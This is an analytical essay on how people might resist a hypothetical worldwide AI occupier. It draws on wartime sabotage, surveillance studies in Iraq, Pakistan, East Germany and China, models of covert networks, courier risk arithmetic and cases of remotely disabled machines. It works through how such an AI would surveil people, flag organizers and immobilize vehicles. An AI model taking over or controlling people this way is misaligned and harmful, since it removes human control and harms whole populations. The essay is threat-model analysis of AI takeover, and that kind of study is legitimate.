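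Harrison (2023), in *Economic Warfare*, draws a similar lesson from the blockades and bombing of the two world wars. Modern economies proved resilient under attack, and economic warfare was slow to work but powerful in the end. He concludes that economic and military measures complement each other and that neither can replace the other. People resisting a worldwide AI occupier would have to supply both kinds of measures.

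### Too few cases for a success rate

We can't reliably estimate how often such resistance works from these four cases. If we count the Norwegian and French operations as successes and the Ruhr and the Dutch strike as failures, half succeeded. But even if the four were a random sample of all such efforts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 7 to 93 percent. They are also not a random sample. Historians have written so much about them because they were dramatic or because many people died, and three of the four were against the same occupier in the same war, which it was by then losing to other armies.

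It is also hard to judge whether these campaigns succeeded. The Ruhr resistance looks like a failure if judged in September 1923, when it ended, but perhaps a partial success if judged in 1925, when the troops left. The heavy-water sabotage succeeded completely if the aim was to deny Germany a resource, but it may not have changed the outcome of the war. Broadberry and Harrison (2025), in *Do Economic Warfare & Sanctions Work*, find the same difficulty in three centuries of economic warfare, because so much else was usually changing at the same time. They also find that countermeasures blunted attacks but were costly, so an occupier that kept its trains running may still have spent heavily to do so.

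The work slowdowns that Milward thought so important are even harder to count. They were millions of small decisions in mines and workshops, with no date or leader, and the workers had good reason to leave no record.

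## Field studies of surveillance and dissent

An AI occupier would probably know much more about the people it ruled than German inspectors knew about French factory workers. Surveillance can identify opposition members and show whom they call or meet, so one arrest can lead to others. It can also deter people from joining. A ruler who knows the names of a few organizers can arrest them instead of punishing a whole village. Researchers have measured some of these effects in Iraq, Africa, Pakistan, East Germany and China.

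### Mobile phones in Iraq and Africa

Mobile phones help insurgents coordinate attacks, but they also give away insurgents' locations and let neighbors report them privately. Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, tested which effect was larger in Iraq, where phone companies built a network almost from nothing during the war. They combined the locations and start dates of more than 2,400 phone towers with records of about 169,000 attacks on American-led and Iraqi government forces from 2004 to 2009. Land disputes and slow officials often delayed the towers, so the month a tower began working depended partly on chance.

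Some towers brought coverage to new areas, while others only added capacity where phones already worked. If violence had been falling for some unrelated reason, it should have fallen around both kinds of tower. In the four months after a tower began working, attacks fell by about 40 percent of their average level where coverage was new, but not where it already existed. The effect on whole districts was smaller. A typical increase in the number of towers reduced attacks the following month by about 10 percent, and the effect faded after about two months.

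American forces could intercept calls and track phones, which helped them kill senior insurgents such as Abu Musab al-Zarqawi in 2006. But senior insurgents operated over wide areas, so killing them should have reduced attacks across a district, not especially near the new tower. Shapiro and Weidmann therefore attribute most of the drop to residents who phoned in tips. The effect was also largest in Sunni areas, where informing had probably been most dangerous. They could not check this explanation directly, because the records of tips and intercepts are secret. The insurgents adapted to some extent. Improvised bombs became less common around new towers, but mortar attacks, which they could launch from farther away, did not.

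In Africa, by contrast, phone coverage seems to have increased violence. Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, divided the continent into 10,674 squares about 55 kilometers across and compared phone coverage in 2007 with deadly violence in 2008. Without coverage, an otherwise average square had about a 1 percent chance of conflict. Coverage raised this by 0.5 to 3 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. Pierskalla and Hollenbach think phones helped rebel leaders coordinate distant units and check that members were doing their share. The effect was less certain in some models that allowed for violence spreading between neighboring squares.

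Shapiro and Weidmann suspect that part of this increase is a reporting bias, because the data come from news reports and journalists hear about more of the violence that occurs where people have phones. Pierskalla and Hollenbach reply that the effect was weaker far from capital cities, where such a bias should have been strongest. The true effect may be positive but smaller than they estimated.

Both findings could be correct, since a tip is useful only to a government that can act on it. American troops could raid a house within hours, but many African governments could not. An AI occupier might be able to act on tips quickly near its drones but not elsewhere. It would also get fewer tips than the Americans did if nobody wanted it to win, although it could pay for them.

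Shapiro and Siegel point out in *Coordination and security* that insurgents in Afghanistan and India attacked mobile networks, while those in Iraq threatened companies that failed to maintain them. If the tower study is right, the Iraqi insurgents were protecting a network that hurt them more than it helped.

### Drones over Waziristan

Waziristan, a mountainous region of northwestern Pakistan, was a base for al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban when the United States greatly expanded its drone program there in 2008. Armed drones watched the region for long periods and could strike within minutes of finding a target. Mir and Moore, in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, estimate that insurgent attacks fell by 9 to 13 a month during the program, or roughly half, and that casualties fell by 51 to 86 a month. In the year before, the area had suffered about 21 attacks and 100 casualties a month.

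The strikes killed too few people and did too little damage to explain the whole decline. Fear of being targeted explains much of the rest, so the drones weakened the groups even where they had not identified anyone. In *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, Mir draws on interviews with surviving mid-level members of both groups, who described desertions and a shortage of men. Fighters avoided routine travel and communication, and leaders and followers suspected one another of spying for the drone program. Mir found no noticeable increase in local recruitment out of anger at civilian deaths. The groups also had trouble using the recruits they did get, because any of them might be an informer.

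Mir thinks two conditions made this possible. The United States knew the local population in detail, from intercepted communications, long observation by drones and data from Pakistani intelligence. It could also act on a lead before the target moved. Its campaign in Yemen struggled. Until 2013 it had no sustained aerial surveillance of the targeted regions there, and it had a weaker local partner and stricter rules for strikes. An AI occupier would presumably act quickly, and it would already hold the phone records and identity databases that the Americans needed Pakistan's help to obtain.

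### Informers in East Germany

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, relied on ordinary citizens who secretly reported on their friends, neighbors and colleagues. In the 1980s these informers made up about 1 percent of the population. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) tests whether this surveillance had effects after Germany reunified in 1990. It compares counties on either side of the old district borders, because Stasi offices in different districts recruited informers at different rates.

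Lichter and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in the density of Stasi informers, which was more than a third of the average, reduced people's trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation. It also reduced their interest in politics and their intention to vote, lowered their monthly income by 84 euros, and raised the share of their time they spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. These effects are modest, but they persisted after the Stasi had gone. They suggest that a resistance movement might have trouble recruiting in places that had many informers, even after the informers stopped reporting, because new members have to trust people whose loyalty they can't check. The study doesn't measure how many protests the informers prevented.

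Surveillance by machines may damage trust less than surveillance by people. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu 2020) surveyed more than 500 students at two Chinese universities and found that both kinds of surveillance discouraged civic participation, but that digital surveillance did less harm to trust between people. A phone that records a conversation gives its owner no reason to suspect friends or relatives of informing. An AI occupier that relied on devices might therefore frighten people away from resistance while leaving intact the friendships that resistance could later draw on. Using paid informers as well would make its surveillance less subtle, but would also create the suspicion that crippled the groups in Waziristan.

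### Cameras and arrests in China

A dictator usually doesn't know who his most determined opponents are, because people hide their opinions from him. He can still isolate them by providing everyone with benefits such as public welfare, which give moderate critics less reason to join them. Once he can identify them, arresting them is cheaper than providing these benefits. Xu (2020) tested this explanation in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* using the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system that began with population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring, and later added street cameras.

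Chinese counties completed the system at different times, so researchers could compare counties that had it with counties that did not yet have it. Counties with the system spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided less welfare and fewer other public goods. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2021) reaches a compatible conclusion from a mathematical model in which technology helps both the ruler and his opponents. In the model, the ruler can still gain an advantage if technology helps him stop opponents before they mobilize.

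This is worrying for people who hope to win concessions from an AI occupier. An AI that depended on human workers would have to keep them fed and able to work. But it might provide hospitals or better rations partly to discourage resistance, and it would have less reason to provide them once it could find the organizers.

Facial recognition seems to reduce protest more than cameras alone do. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a study presented in August 2026, used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial-recognition capacity had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Camera density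 alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. In the most heavily monitored places, cameras reduced protest only within about 200 meters, and some protests may have moved slightly farther away.

The likely reason is that a camera only makes people cautious while they are in front of it, whereas police can use facial recognition to identify protesters and visit them before the next protest. But cities that buy facial recognition may also have larger police forces or more cautious citizens, so the technology may not be the only reason they have fewer protests.

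Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, report that people in China follow everyday rules more closely under pervasive monitoring, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being monitored and revise their estimate of the risk. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, based on a survey experiment and 50 interviews in China, found that learning more about digital control made people support it less. An AI occupier might therefore prefer to keep its surveillance inconspicuous, although this would deter fewer people.

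### A thousand organizers among ten million people

All the watchers in these studies relied on human analysts and saw only part of what people did. Researchers could measure an effect because some places had more surveillance than others, so their results may not hold for a country where surveillance is everywhere. For example, protesters who moved 300 meters away from a camera would have gained nothing if the new spot had a camera too.

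Human analysts limit surveillance mainly because most suspects turn out to be innocent. Suppose a country has 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are organizing resistance. The occupier has a test that catches 99 percent of organizers and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag

1,000 × 0.99 = 990 organizers

and

9,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 other people.

Only 990 of the roughly 11,000 people flagged, or 9 percent, are organizers. Ordinary people outnumber organizers by almost ten thousand to one, so even this very accurate test flags many of them by mistake.

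If following one suspect day and night takes 20 officers working in shifts, following all 11,000 or so flagged suspects would take about 220,000. A country of 10 million would have only 200,000 soldiers and police at the old counterinsurgency ratio of 20 per 1,000 inhabitants. A human government therefore has to choose which suspects to pursue, and many organizers escape attention. It could instead arrest everyone flagged, but it would jail ten innocent people for each organizer, and the families of the innocent would learn that staying out of trouble was no protection.

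Machine analysis removes much of this limit, since an AI occupier could examine the messages, payments and movements of all 11,000 people for months without assigning an officer to any of them. At its height, the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees, or one for every 180 East Germans. Karnofsky's 300 million AI copies would be one for every 27 people on Earth.

A second test with the same error rates would leave about 980 organizers and only 10 innocent people if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. But the two tests would often wrongly flag the same people. A nurse who visits many homes at odd hours, for example, looks suspicious in both her phone records and her travel records. If the second test also flagged a tenth of the innocent people flagged by the first, about 1,000 of them would remain, making up about half of the final list.

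False alarms also protect a movement less as it grows. If there were 100,000 organizers instead of 1,000, the first test would flag 99,000 of them and 9,900 other people, so 91 percent of those flagged would be organizers. The occupier would have little trouble finding organizers, though it might struggle to arrest so many.

The assumed 99 percent detection rate is probably the weakest part of the example. An occupier learns to recognize organizers from those it has already caught, and the others may have escaped because they behave differently. The occupier can't measure how many it has missed without another way of finding them.

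### People with nothing to find

An AI occupier with unlimited capacity for analysis would still need information to analyze. Two farmers talking in a field without devices leave no record of what they said, though a camera on the road might show that they met. People can also mislead the occupier. Some will report personal enemies as organizers, and a few informers may work for the resistance while supplying just enough accurate information to keep the occupier's trust. The occupier could check such reports against other data, but it would have little of that data where sensors were scarce.

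Surveillance is least effective against people who do nothing until the day they act. In June 1989, the Stasi estimated that East Germany's opposition groups had about 2,500 active members. On October 9, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. The Stasi knew the organized dissidents well and had placed informers among them, but most of the marchers had never belonged to a group. Many decided to go only when they expected others to go too, so in June informers had no decision to report.

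A more capable observer might have noticed that people were complaining more, or predicted that a large crowd would form if the first demonstrations went unpunished. It could hardly have identified the 70,000 in advance, but it could have arrested the people most likely to start a demonstration, which is the approach the Chinese studies describe.

This kind of surprise helps some forms of resistance more than others. A crowd can form in a day, and workers can decide to stay home on the same morning, but an armed campaign needs weapons and practice beforehand.

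### The price of staying hidden

Armed groups have survived heavy surveillance, usually by becoming smaller and less active. In Northern Ireland, the Provisional IRA fought British rule from 1969 until the 1990s, even though British intelligence had recruited agents throughout the organization. One of them, known as Stakeknife, worked in the unit that looked for informers. The IRA reorganized in the late 1970s, partly into small cells, and relied on perhaps a few hundred active members. Deaths in the conflict fell from nearly 500 in 1972 to fewer than 100 in most years of the 1980s, partly because of surveillance.

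Simple arithmetic shows why size and activity matter so much. Suppose each member of a group has a 2 percent chance of being discovered in any month, independently of the others. The chance that a group of ten gets through a year without losing anyone is

0.98^(10 × 12) ≈ 9 percent.

If the members met and traveled half as often, and this halved the risk, the chance would rise to about 30 percent. A group of three that stayed as active as before would have a chance of about 48 percent, and a group of a hundred would have essentially none. The safest group would be too small and inactive to accomplish much. Losing one member doesn't necessarily destroy a group, particularly if he knows few of the others, but each arrest gives an occupier new contacts to examine.

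The groups in Waziristan suffered in this way too. Johnston and Sarbahi's *The Impact of U.S. Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* found some evidence that drone strikes helped counterterrorism between 2007 and 2011, but no sign of long-term effects. Mir found that the damage to both groups lasted until 2014, and he credits Pakistani ground operations with consolidating the gains. But the Pakistani Taliban survived. Several of its factions reunited in 2020, and its attacks increased sharply after the Afghan Taliban took Kabul in 2021.

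Al-Qaeda in Iraq had a similar recovery. By 2010 American and Iraqi forces had killed or captured most of its leaders. American troops left at the end of 2011, and in 2014 the group's successor, the Islamic State, seized Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities.

Both groups recovered after a foreign army withdrew or a friendly government came to power in a neighboring country. People hiding from a worldwide AI occupier could not count on either, so they would have to keep enough members and skills to exploit a failure in the AI's sensor network or a conflict between it and another AI.

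## Organizing without electronic communications

An AI occupier that ran the phone network could read, delay or forge anything people sent over it. A resistance movement would have to rely on conversation, paper and messengers. These leave fewer records than phones do, but they are slow, and each messenger is another person the occupier might notice.

### Secrecy and efficiency

In 1981, the sociologist Bonnie Erickson compared several secret societies, including the prisoners' underground in Auschwitz, the Norwegian wartime resistance and marijuana users in an English town. *Covert networks* (Oliver, 2014) reviews her work and later studies. Erickson thought that danger makes people recruit those they already trust, so the shape of a secret group depends largely on who knew whom beforehand. In Auschwitz, a few people controlled recruitment and the network formed around them. Recruitment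 among the marijuana users was decentralized, and so was their network.

Carlo Morselli and colleagues argued in 2007 that a covert group's structure also depends on its aim. Drug traffickers want to be paid soon and often, so they have to communicate a great deal, which tends to produce busy central figures. Terrorists may prepare for years for a single attack and can communicate less. Oliver points out that Morselli's claims about structure rest on one network of each type. If the distinction holds, a strike committee that had to find food for strikers every week would have to communicate often, as traffickers do, and would be much easier to detect than a group waiting for one particular day.

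Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009) model the trade-off between secrecy and communication mathematically in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*. They score a network's communication by how few steps a message needs between each pair of members. They score its secrecy by the share of members who would stay hidden if one were exposed, assuming that each of that person's direct contacts is then discovered with probability p. The best network has the highest product of the two scores.

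In a group of ten people who all talk to each other, every pair is one step apart, so the communication score is 1. Exposing one member puts the other nine at risk, and the secrecy score is 0.9(1 − p). In a star, where nine people talk only to a tenth in the middle, 9 of the 45 pairs are one step apart and the other 36 are two steps apart. The communication score falls to 45/81, or about 0.56, while the secrecy score rises to 0.9 − 0.18p because most members have only one contact.

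| Chance of finding each contact (p) | Everyone linked | Star |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 50 percent | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 90 percent | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The star performs best once p exceeds one half, whatever the size of the group. An AI occupier with good records of who meets whom would presumably push p well above that. But the star does well partly because the model stops after one round of arrests. If the police went on to arrest contacts of contacts, they could start with any member, reach the center, and then reach everyone else.

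The first version also assumes that all members are equally likely to be exposed, so the person in the middle of the star is caught first only 10 percent of the time. In a second version, people with more contacts are more likely to be exposed, and that figure rises to 36 percent. Lindelauf and colleagues find that wheels, cell-like structures and rings with extra links do better under this second assumption. *A game of hide and seek in networks* (2020) studies a related problem in which a leader picks a hiding place in a network and an enemy can attack one member. The leader is safest where few people can reach him, but he is also least able to lead from there.

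Close-knit groups are particularly sensitive to better surveillance. *Mathematical Models of Radicalization and Terrorism* (Chuang and D'Orsogna, 2019) describes a model in which all members of a group know each other and the authorities have a chance p of detecting each link. Groups of about 1/(2p²) members or more are likely to be found. That limit is 50 people when p is 10 percent and about 12 when p is 20 percent, so doubling the chance of detecting each link cuts the safe size to a quarter.

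### Networks that nobody designed

Conspirators seldom get to choose how their network is structured. The Provisional IRA tried to organize in cells in the early 1970s, but according to the sociologist Nick Crossley, members of different cells often knew each other already, which defeated the purpose of separating them. Oliver found no evidence that members of covert networks can see the whole network, let alone redesign it. Her review also shows that researchers agree on little. Some describe covert networks as sparse, but the share of possible links that exist ranges from about 9 percent in one case to 43 percent in another.

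Crossley reports that the British suffragettes' network became sparser as they grew more militant. The models would predict this for people under increasing pressure, but groups preparing an attack have often done the opposite. In *Dynamic Patterns of Terrorist Networks*, McMillan, Felmlee and Braines (2020) found that eleven Islamist attack networks tended to become better connected as an attack approached, and that people who were already central gained still more contacts. One possible reason, discussed by Chuang and D'Orsogna, is that rearranging a group takes time away from its main goal, so members do it only if they feel threatened. People under an AI occupier would feel threatened from the start, but they would still have to meet, rehearse and share out equipment before doing anything large.

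*Leaderless Covert Networks* (Husslage, Lindelauf and Hamers, 2012) reports that the network behind the 2002 Bali bombing combined secrecy and efficiency without a clear leader. This is weak evidence that such networks usually work, because a group that failed early would probably never have been studied. *Success, Lethality, and Cell Structure Across the Dimensions of Al Qaeda* (Helfstein and Wright, 2011) found that attacks by the loose movement al-Qaeda inspired succeeded more often than those by its central organization but caused fewer casualties. Loose groups may succeed more often because they attempt easier attacks. An AI occupier could tolerate many small successful attacks if none damaged equipment it had trouble replacing.

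### Five couriers

Suppose a message passes through five couriers, each with a 98 percent chance of going unnoticed. The whole chain works unobserved with probability

0.98^5 ≈ 90 percent.

Those are good odds for a single order. For fifty orders in a row, they become

0.98^250 ≈ 0.6 percent.

The chance that every message has gone unobserved is below half after the seventh. For an even chance of sending all fifty unobserved, the risk of each courier being noticed would have to fall from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 360.

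Couriers are also slow. If a message passes through five links and each takes a day, an order and its reply take ten days. A leader who waited for each reply before sending the next order could send about three a month, while the occupier could change its plans within minutes.

A wider network is faster but riskier. If one person tells ten, each of them tells ten more, and those hundred each tell another ten, the order reaches 1,110 people in three days. At the same 2 percent risk, the occupier would notice about 22 of the deliveries.

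The calculation assumes that each delivery succeeds or fails independently. In practice, once the occupier has noticed a courier, it will probably keep watching him, so failures would come in clusters. A long series of deliveries without a failure is therefore somewhat more likely than 0.6 percent, but the first failure does more damage, because the occupier may let the courier keep working and follow him to his contacts.

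A movement without electronic communications can carry out a few large operations planned long in advance, or many small ones that need no orders, but it would have great trouble running a campaign that reacts to events. French resistance groups got around this problem in June 1944 by listening for prearranged phrases on the BBC, which reached all of them at once without revealing who was listening. That required a transmitter in a country the Germans didn't control, and under a worldwide occupier there would be no such country.

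### Bin Laden's letters

Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, hid from the United States for almost ten years after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and corresponded by courier. Liam Collins of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point estimated from captured letters that a message and its answer probably took at least a week, even within one region of Pakistan. Bin Laden accepted the delay. He told a deputy to limit visits to necessary business "even if this slows down the work", and he postponed his son's training for safety.

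Al-Qaeda could not mount another significant attack on the United States in those years. Slow communication only partly explains this, since the group was also losing leaders to arrests and drone strikes. Bin Laden also had trouble controlling his allies. *Letters from Abbottabad*, the Combating Terrorism Center's study of 17 captured documents, shows him repeatedly urging affiliated groups to stop attacks that were killing Muslims. They might have ignored him on the telephone too, but a leader who can send only occasional letters has little chance of finding out what people are doing and even less chance of stopping them.

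Osama bin Laden's couriers eventually gave him away. The search began with one courier's nickname, nine years before American forces raided bin Laden's house, according to the CIA (2022). Prisoners had supplied the nickname. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials* (2011), intelligence officers took years to learn the courier's real name, about two more to identify the areas where he worked, and over a year after that to find his home. A conversation he held elsewhere helped them locate him, Kompas (2011) reported, and in August 2010 he unknowingly led them to a compound in Abbottabad.

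Osama bin Laden's compound was worth about a million dollars but had no telephone or internet connection, and its residents burned their trash while their neighbors put theirs out for collection. An official said at a briefing that this caution "reinforced our belief that we were on the right track". Officials had known about the house for years, however, and did not look at it closely until his courier went there. An AI occupier that could compare every house in the country with its neighbors might have noticed it without the courier.

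When American troops killed bin Laden in May 2011, they took roughly 100 flash drives, which according to the Press Herald appeared to hold his correspondence with associates around the world. The raid captured years of carefully delivered messages at once.

### Provenzano's notes

Bernardo Provenzano, a boss of the Sicilian Mafia, lasted much longer. He went into hiding in 1963 and in later years ran his organization through small typed notes (*pizzini*) that trusted people carried by hand. Police arrested him in April 2006 after following parcels of clean laundry from his family to a farmhouse near Corleone, his home town. They found hundreds of notes, which helped them identify other members.

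Bernardo Provenzano evaded arrest for 43 years with help that people hiding from an AI occupier could not count on. Many Sicilians were loyal to the Mafia or afraid of it, some officials probably protected him, and for much of that time the police did not look very hard. Slow mail also suited his business, since a dispute over a building contract could wait two weeks for his decision. After the Mafia's bombings of 1992 and 1993 brought thousands of soldiers to Sicily, he favored avoiding spectacular violence, and he stayed free partly because this gave the state fewer reasons to hunt him. A resistance movement could do the same only by leaving its opponent alone.

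### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002 the US military held Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise that combined computer simulation with live forces. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, a hostile state in the Persian Gulf, against Blue, the American side. Blue knocked out Red's communication lines and expected Van Riper to switch to satellite and mobile phones, which it could monitor. Instead he used motorcycle messengers and signals hidden in the call to prayer. Blue failed to see his attack coming, and Red's missiles and small boats sank 16 of its ships in the simulation.

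The organizers restored the ships, continued the exercise, and restricted what Red could do, for example by making it reveal some of its air defenses. Van Riper stopped commanding Red and complained that the outcome had been scripted. General William Kernan, who ran the exercise, replied that its purpose was to test new concepts, and that thousands of troops could not be sent home just because the fleet had been lost in the first days. Defenders have also argued that artificial conditions left the ships more exposed than they would have been in war. The military later acknowledged in its own report that the restrictions had ensured a Blue victory.

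Van Riper's complaint about the later stages seems justified, but it doesn't settle what the first stage proved. He had to hide preparations for a single surprise attack by forces that already had their missiles, boats and trained crews. That fits the courier calculation, in which a few orders have a good chance of getting through. Nobody tested whether Red could have kept communicating this way for a year. A resistance movement would also have to obtain its equipment under surveillance, and an AI occupier might notice the equipment even if it missed the messengers.

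### People without phones

All of these people were hiding from human investigators, who could watch only a few places at a time. An occupier with cameras on most streets could record the couriers' movements and learn a lot from them without knowing what the couriers carried. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) found that four times and locations were enough to single out 95 percent of people in a set of phone records covering 1.5 million. Someone who leaves their phone at home stays out of such records but is still visible to the cameras, and the gap in their phone's location data may attract attention.

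How much attention a person attracts by not carrying a phone depends on how many other people don't carry one. Suppose 300,000 people in a country of 10 million carry no phone, mostly small children, the old and the poor, and that all 1,000 organizers of a resistance movement are among them. A person without a phone then has a 1 in 300 chance of being an organizer, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the whole population. That is still far too weak a clue for an arrest, but an occupier with spare analytical capacity could check which of the 300,000 kept meeting each other. If the occupier cut off phone service to punish a district, it would lose this clue there, because nobody in the district would have a working phone.

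Meetings that the AI itself arranges are the least suspicious. An AI that depends on human workers has to bring repair crews together every day, and people who work side by side can talk without a courier. If they wore the cameras and earpieces that Cotra describes, the AI would hear them, but it would still have to distinguish ordinary complaints from the beginning of a strike.

### Keeping an AI guessing

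Private communication could help people even if the occupying AI knew that they were planning something. If the AI can read everyone's plans, it needs to prepare only for the one they have chosen and can spend the rest of its effort planning further ahead. If it can't read them, it has to prepare for several plans at once. Secure rooms and channels would take away some of the advantage the AI has when it can see everything people do and they can see only part of what it does.

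Keeping its plans off electronic networks helps a movement mostly because an AI occupier then needs more physical forces to stop it. Suppose the movement has enough people to act in one of ten districts, and stopping them takes 100 armed machines. If the AI doesn't know which district they will choose, it needs 1,000 machines, or a reserve that can arrive in time. Thinking through ten plans instead of one would take it little extra effort, since it could give each plan to a different copy of itself.

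This argument is most convincing for an AI of roughly human ability that has escaped while governments still control their own buildings. After a takeover, there might be no secure rooms left. People may also have so few options that the occupier could guess them, for example if a region has only one power plant. Unpredictability is also most useful to a side that can change its plans. If the occupier moved its machines on Monday, people who depended on five couriers would not receive new orders until Saturday.

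## Vehicles, weapons and tools disabled from a distance

Many modern machines stay connected to their manufacturers, who can track them, change their software or switch them off. An AI occupier that ran the manufacturers' computers could therefore disable a resistance movement's trucks without sending a robot or a soldier, even if the movement had kept its plans secret.

### Machines that stopped working

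In the spring of 2022, Russian troops emptied a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine. They took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million, according to Fylyppov and Lister's *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. Some went to Chechnya, about 1,100 kilometers away, where the combine harvesters would not start because someone had locked them remotely. This account comes mainly from one contact, who did not say how many machines had the lock. The trade magazine Farm Equipment credits the dealer, Agrotek, with locking them, but The Drive's *John Deere tractors stolen by Russia in Ukraine remotely disabled* notes that early reports did not say who had done so. The Swedish manufacturer Väderstad, whose machinery the troops also took, mentioned a remote lock too, according to DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022). The unnamed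 contact thought the thieves had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the locks, but it is unclear whether they succeeded.

On February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers entered the network that managed the KA-SAT satellite internet service. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that they used ordinary management commands to overwrite data that customers' modems needed to connect. Tens of thousands of modems went offline, including most of the active ones in Ukraine. A factory reset could restore a modem, but sending a new one was often quicker, and Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by March 30. Britain, the United States and the EU blamed Russia, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, though Russia denies carrying out such operations.

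The attack also cut the remote connection to about 5,800 German wind turbines, which kept generating under automatic control. Losing a connection stops a machine only if its designers made it depend on one. In December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The operators lost contact with the sites, which kept producing electricity.

In another Polish case, trains stopped without any remote command. Several Impuls trains, made by the Polish company Newag, would not start in 2022 after an independent workshop called SPS had serviced them. SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, to find out why. BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023) describes code that disabled a train if it spent at least ten days at certain workshops, which the train recognized by satellite positioning. Other code stopped a train after someone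 replaced a part, or after a million kilometers. One train reported a broken compressor on a set date, although mechanics found nothing wrong with it. The researchers found undocumented functions in 24 of the 29 trains they analyzed. (Kaspersky's *Hacking a train* gives 24 of 30.)

Six trains stood idle at one railway, and Dragon Sector took more than six weeks to get the first one moving. In *We've not been trained for this*, a talk about the aftermath, q3k says operators had paid Newag more than 20,000 euros to unlock a single train, which took the company ten minutes.

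Newag denies writing the locks. Its white paper, *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025), argues that the company had no motive to cause faults because maintenance is only about 5 percent of its business. Newag has also suggested that competitors tampered with the software. But according to Woźniak's *Newag admits*, Poland's computer emergency team found Dragon Sector's analysis trustworthy, and Newag concedes in its own lawsuit that the researchers installed no modified software. In March 2026, Newag was still suing the researchers and SPS for more than 11 million złoty in two courts, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026).

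The largest shutdown was an accident, caused by a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out on July 19, 2024. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not load the correction, so someone had to restart them by hand. Six days later, the company reported that about 97 percent of its Windows installations were back online.

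Ukraine's army relies heavily on Starlink, a satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage around Kherson during a Ukrainian offensive in September 2022, disconnecting at least a hundred terminals. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, but Musk acknowledges refusing a request that month to activate the service in Crimea. In February 2026, SpaceX and the Ukrainian government introduced a list of approved terminals to stop Russian units from using the service. Terminals not on the list stopped working in Ukraine, so Ukrainian units had to register theirs.

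### Access without a shutdown

In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, tested an electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong. Yutong could access the bus over the mobile network to diagnose faults and update its software, so in theory it could also stop the bus. Norway had about 850 Yutong buses at the time, and there was no evidence that Yutong had ever stopped one.

Reuters reported the same year that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters, which convert the current from solar panels for the grid. Its unnamed sources gave no count and described no misuse. Reuters also reported that someone in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024. A commercial dispute between two suppliers followed, but Reuters could not find out how many inverters had stopped.

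Some European politicians worried in March 2025 that the United States could ground their F-35 fighter jets with a hidden "kill switch". The Pentagon's F-35 office denied that one existed, and nobody has published evidence of one. The United States could still make the aircraft less useful over time by withholding software, data about enemy defenses, and spare parts.

| Case | Dependence | Machines affected | Recovery |
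|---|---|---|---|
| Melitopol, 2022 | Connectivity and positioning | 27 stolen, number locked unknown | Unknown |
| Viasat, 2022 | Connectivity | Tens of thousands of modems | Weeks |
| Starlink near Kherson, 2022 | Connectivity | At least 100 terminals, disputed | Unknown |
| Newag trains, 2022 | Positioning, dates, mileage and approved parts | 24 with undocumented functions, 6 idle at one railway | Over six weeks for the first train |
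| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Update channel | 8.5 million computers | About 97 percent in six days |
| Solar inverters, 2024 | Connectivity | Unknown | Unknown |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Connectivity | More than 30 sites | Generation never stopped |
| Starlink list, 2026 | License check | No reliable count | Only by registering |
| Yutong buses | Update channel | None stopped | Not needed |
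| F-35 | Updates and spare parts | None stopped | Not needed |

### One command and millions of repairs

Viasat's attackers had to break into its network before they could send ordinary commands. Whoever runs a manufacturer's systems can simply send them, and usually knows where each machine is and who owns it. People then have to repair the machines one at a time. If restarting a computer by hand takes 15 minutes, the CrowdStrike failure required up to

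8,500,000 × 0.25 = 2,125,000 hours of work,

which is a year's work for more than a thousand people. They had CrowdStrike's instructions to follow, whereas people under an AI occupier would be in Dragon Sector's position, without documentation or help from the manufacturer.

The occupier could also disable only some machines, as the Starlink list did, such as the trucks in one rebellious district or any van that left its assigned route. Machines that need regular permission to run would be even easier to control, because the occupier could stop them by not renewing it. In late 2025, hundreds of Porsche owners in Russia found that their cars would not start, apparently because a factory-fitted satellite alarm had lost its connection. If most vehicles worked that way, people who cut the occupier's communications would also immobilize their own transport.

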